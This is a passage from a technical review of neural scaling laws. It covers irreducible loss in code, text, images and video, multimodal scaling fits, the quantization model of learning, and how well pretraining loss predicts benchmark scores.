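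For code, the estimate of irreducible loss depends heavily on which formula is fitted. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) compares the Chinchilla formula with Farseer, which allows the loss to approach zero. The Chinchilla fit has a large irreducible loss and the Farseer fit almost none. The paper defends the near-zero estimate on the grounds that a long enough stretch of code occurs only once in a finite dataset, so only one continuation follows it. This is true of the dataset, but held-out loss is measured on new code, and two programmers can continue the same program differently. The uniqueness of long stretches could let a model memorise its training data completely, but it gives little reason to think that new code is fully predictable.

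### Fits for models trained on several modalities

Later studies trained models on several kinds of data under common conditions. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023) used seven kinds, including text, code, images, speech and molecules, with a single vocabulary of 65,536 tokens. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to each. The formula's constant term, which estimates irreducible loss, was 0.16 nats per token for code, 2.42 for text, 2.84 for image codes and 3.02 for speech. Taken at face value, the figure for code would mean that nearly all of its loss is reducible.

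Some of the published coefficients can't be right. For the largest single-modality setting, 6.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the formula gives plausible losses of 1.7 nats for code and 3.6 for speech. But it gives 18 nats for text and 53 for images, both worse than the 11.1 nats from guessing at random among 65,536 tokens. Rounding errors are far too small to explain this. The measured curves may still show that modalities scale differently, but the printed formulas can't be used to calculate how much loss was reducible in text or images.

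The study's more lasting contribution is a way to describe how modalities affect one another. For a model trained on equal amounts of two kinds of data, i and j, it proposes

joint loss = average of the two separate losses − S + A/N^a + B/D^b

where D is the total number of tokens from both, and A, B, a and b are fitted separately for each pair. S is the synergy, the most that the two kinds of data can help each other. The last two terms represent competition for the model's limited capacity and training, and they shrink with scale. Once S exceeds their sum, joint training beats separate training. For speech and text, Aghajanyan and colleagues predicted that competition would vanish at about 30 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens, and a model of that size did outperform the corresponding single-modality models.

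This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the constant is an entropy. As N and D grow without limit, the joint loss approaches a value S below the average of the separate floors, but the entropy of a collection of text doesn't depend on whether the model was also trained on speech. If the synergy persists in the limit, the separate fits must have overestimated the floors.

Images may lower text loss less than the formula allows. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, trained models on text together with image-text data and counted only text tokens in the loss. They estimate that a model trained on 30 image-text tokens for every 100 text tokens needs 16.9% more total compute to match the text loss of a text-only run. This is less than the 30% that the extra tokens add, so the image-text data offsets only part of the compute it uses. The calculation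 assumes the same constant and exponent for every mixture. Wu and colleagues call the constant a "fitted loss offset", a more cautious name than irreducible loss.

A follow-up, *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), isolated the effect of image content by training pairs of models on the same text in the same order, but with every piece of every image replaced by an identical blank for one model in each pair. The blanks made almost no difference to the loss on pure text, where the fitted constants were 1.829 with images and 1.831 without, and the exponents were equal. On text that accompanied images, the blanks raised the loss by 3.4% at the smallest compute budget and by 8.1% at the largest, which was about 24 times the smallest. Larger models extracted more from the images. A caption is easier to predict for a model that can see what it describes, so the floor of the loss on captions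 depends on what the model sees.

In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) give the best evidence that subtracting a constant from the loss can put different kinds of data on one scale. They trained 457 models that read images and text but write only text, and measured the loss on plain text, image captions, and documents that mix text and images. When the power law is fitted without a constant, loss seems to fall much faster on captions than on plain text, with exponents of 0.061 and 0.042. When each fit includes its own constant, the difference almost disappears.

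| | Fitted constant, nats per token | Loss left after ten times the compute, no constant | Reducible loss left after ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 2.222 | 91% | 69% |
| Image captions | 1.569 | 87% | 69% |
| Mixed documents | 1.966 | 90% | 69% |

The last column again assumes the best division of compute. All three rows concern the same models predicting text tokens, so using them to compare text with pixels would be a large extrapolation.

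The same study also gives reasons for doubt. Shukor and colleagues also trained sparse models, which use only part of the network for each token and reached a lower loss than ordinary models at a given compute budget. Yet their fitted floor was higher, at 2.158 nats against 1.904 on the same three kinds of data. A better model can't make the data less predictable, so the floor is probably compensating for other parts of the formula. The exponent for model size also jumped, from 0.301 to 0.710. The fitted floor also varied with the proportions of the training data, from 1.836 to 1.965.

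The exponents are no more stable. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) summarizes earlier single-modality work as finding that the task and the data mainly set the exponents, while the architecture mainly shifts the starting point. That would make exponents useful for comparing modalities. But *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) finds that the exponent on a given test also depends on the training mixture. On HumanEval, a programming test, a single data exponent for all models explained only 17% of the variation in loss, and removing code or mathematics from the training data made the loss fall more slowly as data grew.

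*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni et al., 2026) found that compute exponents can also depend on architecture. It compared models that receive images through a pretrained visual encoder with models that process raw patches of pixels. On text, the exponents were almost identical, at 0.098 with the encoder and 0.097 without it. On text that accompanies images, they were 0.30 with the encoder and 0.38 without it.

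Their result also conflicts with the agreement between text and captions in the table. By these exponents, ten times the compute leaves 80% of the reducible loss on text but only 50% on image-text data with the encoder. The image-text data here included charts, screenshots and scanned text as well as captions, which may explain part of the conflict. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't identify the floor from six budgets spanning about a factor of ten in compute, so they tested how much it affects the exponents. When they lowered both floors to 5% of their fitted values, the exponent for image-text data with the encoder fell from 0.30 to 0.144 and that for text fell to 0.073. Image-text data still improved faster, but ten times the compute now left 72% of its reducible loss instead of 50%, so these fits support the ranking much better than the size of the gap.

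### How much data vision needs

One comparison does not require estimating the irreducible loss. For a fixed compute budget, researchers train models of several sizes, each on as many tokens as the budget allows, and find the size with the lowest loss. They repeat this at several budgets to measure the exponent b, where the best number of tokens grows with compute C as C^b. No conversion makes cross-entropy on text comparable with squared error on images, but b can be compared between them because subtracting a constant from the loss or changing its unit does not change which size is best.

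In March 2026, Tong and colleagues found that the best amount of training data for their models of text and images grows with compute C as about C^0.53 for language and C^0.63 for vision. The best model size N grows as C^0.47 for language and C^0.37 for vision. The best amount of data therefore grows as N^1.13 for language and N^1.70 for vision, and the ratio of visual to language data grows as N^0.57. That ratio is 14 times as high at 100 billion parameters as at 1 billion, and 51 times as high at 1 trillion. A single network can't have the best size for both. If its size suits the language data, it will be trained on too little visual data, and correcting that means training on far more tokens than language requires.

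The figure for 1 trillion parameters is a long extrapolation from runs of up to about 10^21 FLOP, and it depends on the architecture. In sparse models, the exponents were 0.59 for language and 0.64 for vision. With those exponents, and counting only the parameters active for each token, the same calculation gives ratios of about 5 and 10 instead of 14 and 51.

Other studies do not show the same pattern.

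| Study | b for text | b for visual data | What counts as loss on visual data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henighan and colleagues | 0.27 | 0.35 (32×32 images), 0.29 (video) | Colour values or image codes |
| Shukor and colleagues | 0.48 | 0.48 (captions) | Text tokens |
| Tong and colleagues, ordinary models | 0.53 | 0.63 | Squared error on images |
| Wu and colleagues | about 0.35 | 0.31 to 0.38 | Text tokens |
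| Chen and colleagues, with encoder | 0.58 | 0.54 | Text tokens |
| Chen and colleagues, without encoder | 0.57 | 0.43 | Text tokens |

Much of the disagreement can be explained by what each study's loss covered, shown in the last column. Tong and colleagues' models had to generate images, so the loss covered the visual data themselves. In the three studies that counted only text tokens, the models used images to help predict words, and there was no consistent sign that they needed more data. Yan and colleagues' finding that pixel models need far more tokens per parameter than text models also comes from predicting the image itself.

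The 2020 exponents are the weakest evidence in the table. In 2020, the best allocation in every domain seemed to put most additional compute into larger models, with data growing only as about C^0.3. Hoffmann and colleagues then found that for text, parameters and tokens should grow at roughly equal rates. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* describes a later replication that traced the discrepancy for text to the compute used by the network's last layer, the length of the warm-up at the start of training, and whether the optimizer's settings were adjusted to the scale of the model. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2020 image and video experiments with these details corrected, so the small differences between modalities may reflect the training set-up as much as the data.

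## Which part of the loss carries an ability

Loss is an average over every token, but success at a task may depend on only a few. A model can therefore lower its average loss without gaining a new ability, or gain one while the average hardly changes. Which is more likely depends on which tokens account for the remaining loss, and that differs greatly between a program and a photograph.

### Five tokens in a thousand

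Suppose a program is 1,000 tokens long and only five tokens determine whether it works, such as a comparison sign or the number at which a loop stops. A model that gives each of the five a probability of 0.5 gets them all right 0.5^5 of the time, or 3%. If more training raises each probability to 0.9, the chance becomes 0.9^5, or 59%. The loss on each of the five falls by ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.588 nats, which adds up to 2.94 nats for the whole program but only 0.003 nats per token when averaged over all 1,000.

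If the same 2.94-nat improvement were spread evenly over all 1,000 tokens, the chance of success would rise only from 3.1% to 3.2%. A model could also improve by 0.05 nats per token, 17 times as much, by getting better at comments and indentation, and the chance would stay at 3.1%. When the improvement falls on the five decisive tokens, their mean loss drops from 0.69 to 0.11 nats, which would be easy to see if we measured those tokens alone. But we usually can't tell in advance which five to measure.

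The example assumes that the model draws each token at random from its predictions and that a single wrong token ruins the program. If the model always picked its most probable token, it would get all five right as soon as each probability passed 0.5, so the change could be even more sudden. The effect is softer when there are many ways to write a correct program, as there usually are, or when the model can run its code, since it may then find and fix a mistake.

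A 32×32 image has 3,072 colour values, each a token, so a drop of 0.003 nats per token adds up to about 9 nats per image. That drop might come from predicting something important about the scene, or equally from slightly better guesses at the texture of a wall.

### Fine detail and meaning

Henighan and colleagues estimated an irreducible loss of 2.21 nats per colour value for 32×32 photographs, equivalent to guessing among about nine equally likely values out of 256. Shades a few steps apart look almost the same, so a model could predict nearly everything a person would notice about a pixel and still have most of this loss. Text also has some choices that make little difference to a reader, such as "big" or "large", but far fewer.

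Henighan and colleagues also measured the mutual information between captions and images, which is the average number of nats by which knowing one reduces the loss in predicting the other. They trained models on captions paired with 32×32 images, then compared the loss on an image after its own caption with the loss after a blank one. A model that had never seen a blank caption might do badly for that reason alone, so before the comparison they fine-tuned the models on an even mixture of pairs with and without captions. Without this step, the estimate was about twice as large.

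Models with about a billion parameters extracted roughly 8 nats of information about the image from an average caption. The best models that predicted captions from images had a loss of 3.4 nats per word, so 8 nats is equivalent to two or three words. The fitted irreducible loss was about 5,900 nats per image, and the caption's contribution equals little more than 0.1% of that. The contribution is 0.0026 nats per colour value, slightly less than the drop in loss that took the program's chance of success from 3% to 59%.

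Eight nats is a low estimate of how much meaning an image holds, because many captions had little to do with the picture and the amount of information models extracted was still growing with the logarithm of model size. In theory, mutual information is the same in both directions, but models that predicted captions from images extracted much less than models that predicted images from captions. Henighan and colleagues suspect that getting meaning out of an image takes more processing. Even a 100-word description that followed entirely from the image would contain only about 340 nats at 3.4 nats per word, or 6% of the irreducible loss.

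In video, an important event can account for an even smaller share of the loss. Suppose a ball is rolling towards the edge of a table, and a model considers it equally likely to fall or stop. An otherwise identical model that could tell which would happen would have a total loss 0.69 nats (ln 2) lower on that clip. For a clip of 4,096 tokens, the length Henighan and colleagues used, that is less than 0.0002 nats per token.

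Similar arithmetic explains why a model's likelihood, the probability it gives to real images, can be a poor measure of how good its own images look. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) considers a mixture that draws from a good image model 1% of the time and outputs noise the other 99%. The mixture gives every real image at least a hundredth of the probability the good model does, so its loss is higher by at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats per image. For a 32×32 image, this is 0.0015 nats per colour value. The losses of different models on such images can differ by thousands of nats per image.

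A model can also generate convincing pictures but have a very poor loss on new images, for example if it stores its training images and adds imperceptible noise to them. If this model replaces the noise in the mixture, 99% of the output looks realistic, and the loss is again at most 4.61 nats worse than the good model's.

The mixture that mostly outputs noise could still be useful. When it classifies a real image or fills in a missing part, the good model gets almost all the weight because it assigns the visible pixels a much higher probability than the noise model does. Theis and colleagues conclude that researchers should test a model directly on its intended application. Similarly, a language model that wrote gibberish 99% of the time without a prompt could still write well after a sensible one, because the prompt would be far more probable under its good component.

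These are constructed cases, but in practice loss and visible quality often improve together. Henighan and colleagues gave their models the top half of an image to complete, and the larger models, which also had lower losses, produced more realistic results. The link is weaker across different methods. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) finds that models with better likelihoods often have slightly worse FID scores, but its own method had both the best likelihood and the best FID among several models with similar likelihoods.

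### Classification near the floor

An experiment by Henighan and colleagues suggests that the last part of the reducible loss includes more than texture, even if most of an image's information is fine detail. They took their 32×32 image models, replaced the output layer with a new classifier, and fine-tuned the whole network on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, at the same resolution. The classification loss and the error rate both fell as a power law in model size. This trend continued far beyond about 10 million parameters, where the generative loss (the loss at predicting the image itself) had nearly flattened. Networks trained on the labels without pretraining overfitted.

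The flattening looks less severe when we count nats per image instead of per colour value. In the paper's fit, going from 10 million to 400 million parameters lowers the generative loss from 2.41 to 2.33 nats per colour value, or about 3%. Over a whole image that is roughly 250 nats, about 30 times the information that the models extracted from a caption. Even a small part of those 250 nats could hold a lot of information about which objects are in the picture.

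Henighan and colleagues conclude that the last bit of reducible loss still holds a lot of information about what an image means. Their second interpretation is that pretraining acts as a regularizer, keeping a large network from simply memorising the labelled examples. The trend comes from models of different sizes, so it can't separate the benefit of a lower loss from the benefit of a bigger network that pretraining has made usable. Comparing snapshots of one model at different losses would be a better test. On either interpretation, an image model whose loss is close to its floor may still gain a lot from scale.

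They also looked at which images had the largest improvement in loss between a model with 100,000 parameters and one with 400 million. Loss typically improved most on complex, colourful scenes with people or crowds, and least on black-and-white images and simple backgrounds. This doesn't show whether the improvement came from objects or texture, because a crowd has more of both than a plain background.

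### Easy, hard and improving tokens in text

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports the loss on each of about 10 million tokens for several sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available language models. Losses near zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them. But they added little to the mean loss, which came mostly from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits. A loss in that range means the model gave the right token a probability between 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,024. These tokens may include both difficult steps in an argument and names that nobody could have guessed.

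Average loss can also fall while many tokens don't improve. In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) continued training TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 15 billion tokens from mathematical web pages. They tracked its loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens. The loss fell notably on only 26% of these tokens. It stayed low on 51%, stayed high on 11%, and rose on 12%.

Lin and colleagues then trained TinyLlama on selected tokens, which they chose using a reference model trained on half a billion tokens of high-quality mathematics. At each step, they updated TinyLlama only on the 60% of tokens where its loss exceeded the reference model's by the most. Average accuracy on nine mathematics tasks reached 38.1%, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training on the same pages. During training, accuracy on two of the tests rose as the loss on selected tokens fell, but a lower loss on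 the other tokens went with lower accuracy.

The result shows that lower loss on every token isn't necessary for better performance, but it doesn't identify which tokens matter for performance. The method picks tokens that the model can still learn to predict, whether or not an answer depends on them. The method also relies on the reference model, whose training data included material much closer to the tests than ordinary web pages are. When Lin and colleagues trained the reference model on the same web pages instead, the average gain over ordinary training was only about 3 percentage points. The comparison between loss and accuracy uses only five snapshots from training.

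### Learning in discrete pieces

Michaud and colleagues propose a theory that would explain how the average loss can fall smoothly while individual abilities appear suddenly. They suppose that what a model learns comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta, such as a fact or a simple algorithm. A model has either learned a piece or not. Some pieces help with prediction more often than others, and training picks them up in order of how often they help. They assume that these frequencies follow a power law, so the share of tokens that need piece number k is

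p(k) ∝ k^(−(a+1))

In the simplest version, each token needs exactly one piece. Its loss is u before the model learns that piece and v afterwards. Once the model has learned the first n pieces, the mean loss is v plus (u − v) times the share of tokens that need a piece it still lacks. Adding up p(k) over all the missing pieces gives

L(n) ≈ v + K × (u − v) × n^(−a)

where K depends only on a. This is a power law plus a constant, the form that Henighan and colleagues fitted. If every piece takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size N, and the reducible loss falls as N^(−a). If every piece instead requires a fixed number of examples, n grows with the amount of data D as D^(1/(a+1)), and the reducible loss falls as D^(−a/(a+1)).

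The theory implies that equal drops in loss mean different things even within one kind of data. Learning piece k lowers the mean loss by (u − v) × p(k), so rarer pieces lower it less. The Pythia models had an exponent of about 0.083 for model size. With that exponent, a piece ten times further down the list lowers the loss by a twelfth as much. If one model has already learned ten times as many pieces as another, the same drop in loss would therefore mean about 12 times as many new pieces for it. That need not be 12 times as much ability, because the pieces are ordered by how often they help with prediction, and people may value a rare piece much more than a common one.

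Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data designed to fit it. The data combined 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. A small network had to work out, for each subtask, whether the sum of three particular bits in a string of 100 was odd or even. The network learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while its mean loss followed a power law. This shows that the mechanism can work, but not that natural text has the same structure.

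The evidence from real language models is mixed. For a few tokens, the loss dropped sharply at one model size, as the theory predicts for tokens that depend on a single piece. For most tokens, it improved at several sizes, which the theory can explain only if those tokens depend on several pieces. An example from Henighan and colleagues shows what this might look like. They asked models from the GPT-3 family for 6 times 4. The smallest gave some probability to small numbers near those in the question, somewhat larger models began to favour multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest confidently chose the right answer. The loss on the right answer improved smoothly with size, even though the models seemed to pass through distinct stages.

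Michaud and colleagues looked for the pieces directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those that would push its parameters in similar directions during training. Many groups had a recognisable theme, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The theory predicts that group size falls with rank as a power law with exponent −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result is consistent with the theory but tests it only weakly.

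Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for sudden learning during a single training run. They trained a small transformer to add three-digit numbers, then split the changes in loss by output token and by the direction in which the parameters had moved. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves largely separated the digit positions but did not isolate the skill of carrying a 1, since at most 51% of the tokens in any group needed a carry. Grouping them by the changes in loss along single directions raised that maximum to 97%. In 36% of these groups, the sharpest change came after the average loss had levelled off.

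Kangaslahti and colleagues also found groups that matched grammatical constructions in a model trained on Wikipedia. Both of their models had only three layers, so it is unclear how much of this holds for larger models.

Several parts of the theory remain unproven. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they accept that a smooth process might explain the data more simply. They had only one training run for each model size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise. The theory also assumes the pieces are independent, although some skills surely build on others. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the exponent for model size accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps.

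A smooth power law is weak evidence for discrete pieces, because other mechanisms can also produce one. Cagnetta and colleagues predict their exponents from correlations and entropies in text without assuming any pieces. They also cite work in which power laws appear without explicit power-law structure in the data. The post *neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* describes a theory in which natural data may form either a single continuous surface or many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law. Only the clusters would give discrete subtasks. If the theory is right, learning could be more piecemeal in some modalities than in others.

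Michaud and colleagues suggest that developers could forecast a future ability by estimating how often it would help predict the training data. They did not test this. A forecaster would have to identify the ability before any model had it, then find the tokens that depend on it among billions that do not.

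## From text and code loss to task success

Forecasters can predict test scores from loss without identifying the tokens that matter for an ability. They usually measure loss and test scores on a range of existing models, fit a curve relating the two, and use it to predict the score at a lower loss. This works fairly well for text and code as long as the training data stay the same, but the curve usually changes when the data change.

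### Prediction in two steps

The first step uses a scaling law to turn a compute budget into a loss. The second step turns the loss into a score, typically through an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = g + (m − g) / (1 + exp(s × (L − L_mid)))

Here g is the score from guessing, m is the highest score a model could reach, L_mid is the loss at which a model's score is halfway between g and m, and s sets how steep the curve is. The curve flattens at both ends because a weak model still gets some answers right by luck and a strong one can't score above m.

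Suppose a test has four options per question, so g is 25%, and that m is 100%, L_mid is 2.0 nats and s is 12 per nat. Suppose also that the scaling law has a floor of 1.2 nats and an exponent of 0.15.

| Drop in loss | Compute needed for it | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 to 2.40 | 1.7 times | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| 2.05 to 1.95 | 2.3 times | 51.6% | 73.4% |
| 1.60 to 1.50 | 6.8 times | 99.4% | 99.8% |

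A drop of 0.1 nats adds 22 percentage points in the middle of the curve and 0.4 at either end. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error near 25% is about 1.4 points, so the 0.4-point gain at the high-loss end would be too small to detect. A forecaster whose best model had a loss of 2.4 would see a flat line and couldn't estimate L_mid or s.

The L in the second step can be the pretraining loss or the loss on the task's right answers. The task loss is closer to the score because it gives the probability that the model produces the right answer. Du, Zeng and colleagues point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that the pretraining loss covers every document in the training data, and a test question may resemble very few of them.

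Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, describe early attempts to predict scores directly from compute, data or model size. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report, for example, forecast success at coding this way. The relationship between scores and these quantities was often noisy. Later efforts, such as Meta's for its Llama 3 models, used two steps, first predicting a task-specific loss and then converting it to a score. Some researchers still predict scores directly, as Krajewski and colleagues do with their power law for accuracy.

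### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models. But size proved a poor measure of ability. Du and colleagues note that Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the MMLU exam questions. LLaMA used less compute but trained on more tokens and better-filtered data.

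Du and colleagues therefore compared models by loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, for up to 3 trillion tokens. They saved a snapshot about every 43 billion tokens and tested each one on 12 sets of questions. On each test, the scores of all three sizes followed a single curve when plotted against loss, so a small model trained for a long time and a large model trained briefly did equally well if their losses were equal. Another 28 models, each trained from scratch with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, largely fell on the same curves.

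On eight of the tests, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores rose steadily from the start. The other four consisted of exam questions and school mathematics, in English and in Chinese. On these, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Du and colleagues propose defining emergence by this threshold, η. If guessing counts as a score of zero,

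score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where f rises as the loss falls. Combining this with a scaling law for model size N at a fixed number of training tokens gives the smallest model that has the ability:

N_min = N0 × (η − L_inf)^(−1/α)

This explains why abilities had seemed to appear at particular model sizes. The required size can also grow quickly as the loss threshold falls. With a floor of 1.7 nats and an α of 0.34, a model would have to be 7.7 times as large to reach a threshold of 1.95 nats as to reach one of 2.2.

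The agreement between model sizes is the strongest part of this evidence. The correlations between loss and score, which reached −0.99, are weaker evidence because loss falls and most scores rise during any successful training run. The case for a true threshold is also weaker than the case for a common curve. An S-curve looks flat until shortly before it rises, as in the first row of the table, so scores can stay at the level of guessing and then improve without a break at any particular loss.

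The value of 2.2 means little outside this experiment. Du and colleagues warn that losses are not directly comparable between models trained on different text, and they suggest using a public test set and correcting for vocabulary size. They also checked their result on LLaMA models, using losses and scores read off published charts. Most points fell on a common curve, but early in training the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than smaller models with the same loss. Du and colleagues suspect that smoothing in the charts caused this. They also say that further thresholds at larger scales are not guaranteed.

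### Compression and benchmark scores

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether loss could also rank models from different developers. They compared the loss, in bits per character, of 31 public models with their scores on 12 benchmarks. The models had different training data, tokenizers and architectures. The researchers measured loss on recent text from each benchmark's field, using web pages for knowledge, mostly Python code from GitHub for programming, and research papers for mathematics. Average score fell almost linearly as average loss rose, with a correlation of −0.93 and a typical error of 3.1 percentage points.

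That is a strong result for such a varied group, although the choice of models made a straight line more likely. Huang and colleagues included only well-trained models, because weak ones score close to guessing and their results are noisy. This removes the lower end of the S-curve, and the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight. The upper end was visible on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, where average accuracy had passed 80% and the correlation was only −0.88. For mathematics, they left Alibaba's Qwen models out of the fit because those models appeared to have been trained on benchmark problems. The Qwen models scored above the line.

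How well loss predicts task scores also depends on the text used to measure it. Loss on GitHub code predicted knowledge scores much less well than loss on web pages did, and loss on web pages predicted mathematics scores much less well than loss on mathematics papers did. For MMLU, which draws on exams and textbooks, measuring loss on textbooks instead of web pages strengthened the correlation from −0.89 to −0.93. When models solved mathematics problems by writing short programs, loss on a mixture of Python and mathematics papers predicted their scores better than loss on either alone. A developer interested in one ability should therefore measure loss on text that resembles the task.

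### Tasks without a clean trend

A year later, Lourie and colleagues asked how common such regular relationships are. They went back to results that another team, Gadre and colleagues, had published in 2024 for 46 tasks, and checked each task against a standard form:

score = a × exp(c × L) + b

If a task follows this form, plotting its score against exp(c × L) gives a straight line, which is easy to extrapolate. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, fitted closely. Lourie and colleagues sorted the other 28 into five groups, according to whether the score got worse as the loss fell, changed direction, was very noisy, showed no trend, or rose suddenly.

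Loss can still be related to scores on the other 61%. A task whose score stays flat and then rises suddenly may closely follow an S-curve. If it does, loss determines the score, even though nobody could have extrapolated the rise from the flat part. The choice of models can also hide a trend. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, 200 snapshots of models with up to a billion parameters showed no trend because their losses were too similar. Gadre and colleagues' models covered a wider range of losses and showed a clear trend. Tasks on which scores fall as loss improves are a more serious problem for forecasting.

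Lourie and colleagues also found that apparently harmless changes, such as measuring loss on different data, could reverse a comparison. They compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, both collections of web text and other documents. With loss measured on C4, the two groups performed equally well on HellaSwag at a given loss. With loss measured on a collection of code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed to do much better. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models looked better with loss measured on C4 and worse with loss measured on code.

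A likely explanation is that RedPajama contains much more code than C4. Training on it lowers the loss on code but does little to improve performance on commonsense questions, so a RedPajama model with the same code loss as a C4 model tends to do worse on those questions. The two comparisons used the same models and scores and differed only in the text used to measure the loss.

The details of a test can matter as much. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre and colleagues' results with a second team's on ten shared tasks, and the trend differed visibly on three. On CommonsenseQA, for example, scores moved up and down as loss fell in one study but rose steadily in the other. The two studies differed in model architecture, task wording, and the number of answer choices on CommonsenseQA. Lourie and colleagues describe these as problems with current practice that better methods might solve.

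### Equal loss, unequal transfer

*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that models with the same pretraining loss can perform differently after fine-tuning, depending on their size and the algorithm used to train them. Tay and colleagues also found differences between architectures. Du and colleagues reply that Liu and colleagues' theory applies only to models close to the lowest possible loss, and that large language models are far from it. They also note that both earlier studies fine-tuned their models, while Du and colleagues only prompted theirs.

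The clearest recent example comes from chemistry. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained models to fill in hidden parts of molecules written as strings of characters, then used them to predict molecular properties in 36 tasks. In one experiment, the loss of a model with 4.87 million parameters fell throughout four passes over 42 billion tokens. They froze the network at 17 points during training and trained a simple linear predictor on its internal representations. On 26 of the 36 tasks, lower loss went with worse predictions, and performance peaked before the end of the first pass.

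The change in performance depended on how Sagawa and Kojima lowered the loss. Enlarging the model usually improved performance. Increasing the training data from 0.7 to 2.7 billion tokens typically helped too, but going to 5.3 billion brought little further gain and some deterioration. They also tested how sharply the loss rises when the parameters change slightly, a measure that Liu and colleagues had proposed as a better guide than loss. It did not predict performance on the chemical tasks either.

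The largest of these models had only about 200 million parameters, and predicting a number from a molecule's structure is very different from writing an essay. Still, the experiment rules out the strongest version of the claim, that any drop in loss on the same data means a better model for every purpose.

### How the training data set the curve

The apparent conflict between the 2024 studies and their critics has a partial explanation. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used over 6,000 snapshots of language models to find out what changes the relation between loss on general text and loss on test questions. They counted only the loss on the right answer, given the question. For models trained on the same data, the two losses followed

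L_test = K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

where E_text and E_test are the lowest losses that this kind of model can reach on the two kinds of text after training on those data, and K and κ come from the fit.

The exponent κ determines how much an equal drop in text loss lowers the test loss at different stages. Suppose K is 1 and the reducible part of the text loss falls by 0.2 nats, first from 1.0 to 0.8 and later from 0.4 to 0.2. If κ is 1.5, the test loss falls by 0.28 nats the first time and 0.16 the second. If κ is 0.7, it falls by 0.14 the first time and 0.20 the second. The benefit therefore varies even before the S-curve turns the test loss into accuracy.

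Mayilvahanan and colleagues then changed one part of the training setup at a time. Switching to a different training corpus moved the whole curve substantially, and even removing duplicates from a corpus moved it slightly. Replacing the tokenizer usually made only a small difference once they measured loss per byte, although some published models lay off the expected curve, possibly because those models used the same parameters to read tokens in and to predict them. Replacing a transformer with Mamba, a very different type of network, also made little difference, and changing the model size, context length or optimizer settings made almost none.

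This explains why Du and colleagues, who trained every model on the same mixture, saw one curve for all of them. It also explains the reversals between C4 and RedPajama. It does not explain why scores on some tasks rise and then fall, because a curve that depends only on the data can still have any shape. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also measured test loss instead of accuracy, and lower loss does not always bring higher accuracy. Their Mamba models never did better than guessing on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, but the models' loss on the right answers still followed the formula.

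Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fill part of this gap by plotting accuracy itself. They trained many models with 4 to 268 million parameters on a single corpus of educational web pages and tested them on six sets of multiple-choice questions. For each set, models with similar losses had similar accuracy, even when their architectures were chosen at random. They call this the perplexity–capability correspondence. In their account, the data define a curve of capabilities, the loss determines a model's position on that curve, and the scaling law gives the resources needed to reach that position. The curve may be noisy or go down as well as up.

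Models this small score close to chance on hard tests, so a shared flat line would provide very little evidence of a correspondence. Lourie et al. therefore recommend checking the correspondence on tasks such as ARC-Easy, where small models already show some skill.

They use the correspondence to choose between designs without predicting any ability. For example, they use it to decide where to place the normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a transformer within a manageable range. The original transformer put them after each main step, and most current models put them before. The team trained hundreds of versions of each design with 4, 34 and 134 million parameters and confirmed that both designs fell on the same curve of accuracy against loss, so they only needed to compare losses. Putting the layers before each step gave a lower loss over the sizes they tested and was easier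 to tune. The whole experiment used about as much compute as a handful of training runs with a billion parameters.

The forecast beyond those sizes was less certain. The fitted curves predicted that the older design would eventually perform better if each design had its own irreducible loss, but not if they shared one. According to the paper, the method works only for improving a model on fixed data, because changing the data breaks the correspondence.

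That restriction matters for any comparison between kinds of data. A model trained mainly on code and one trained mainly on prose lie on different curves by construction, so equal drops of 0.05 nats are no reason to expect equal gains on any task.

### How the choice of score creates or removes jumps

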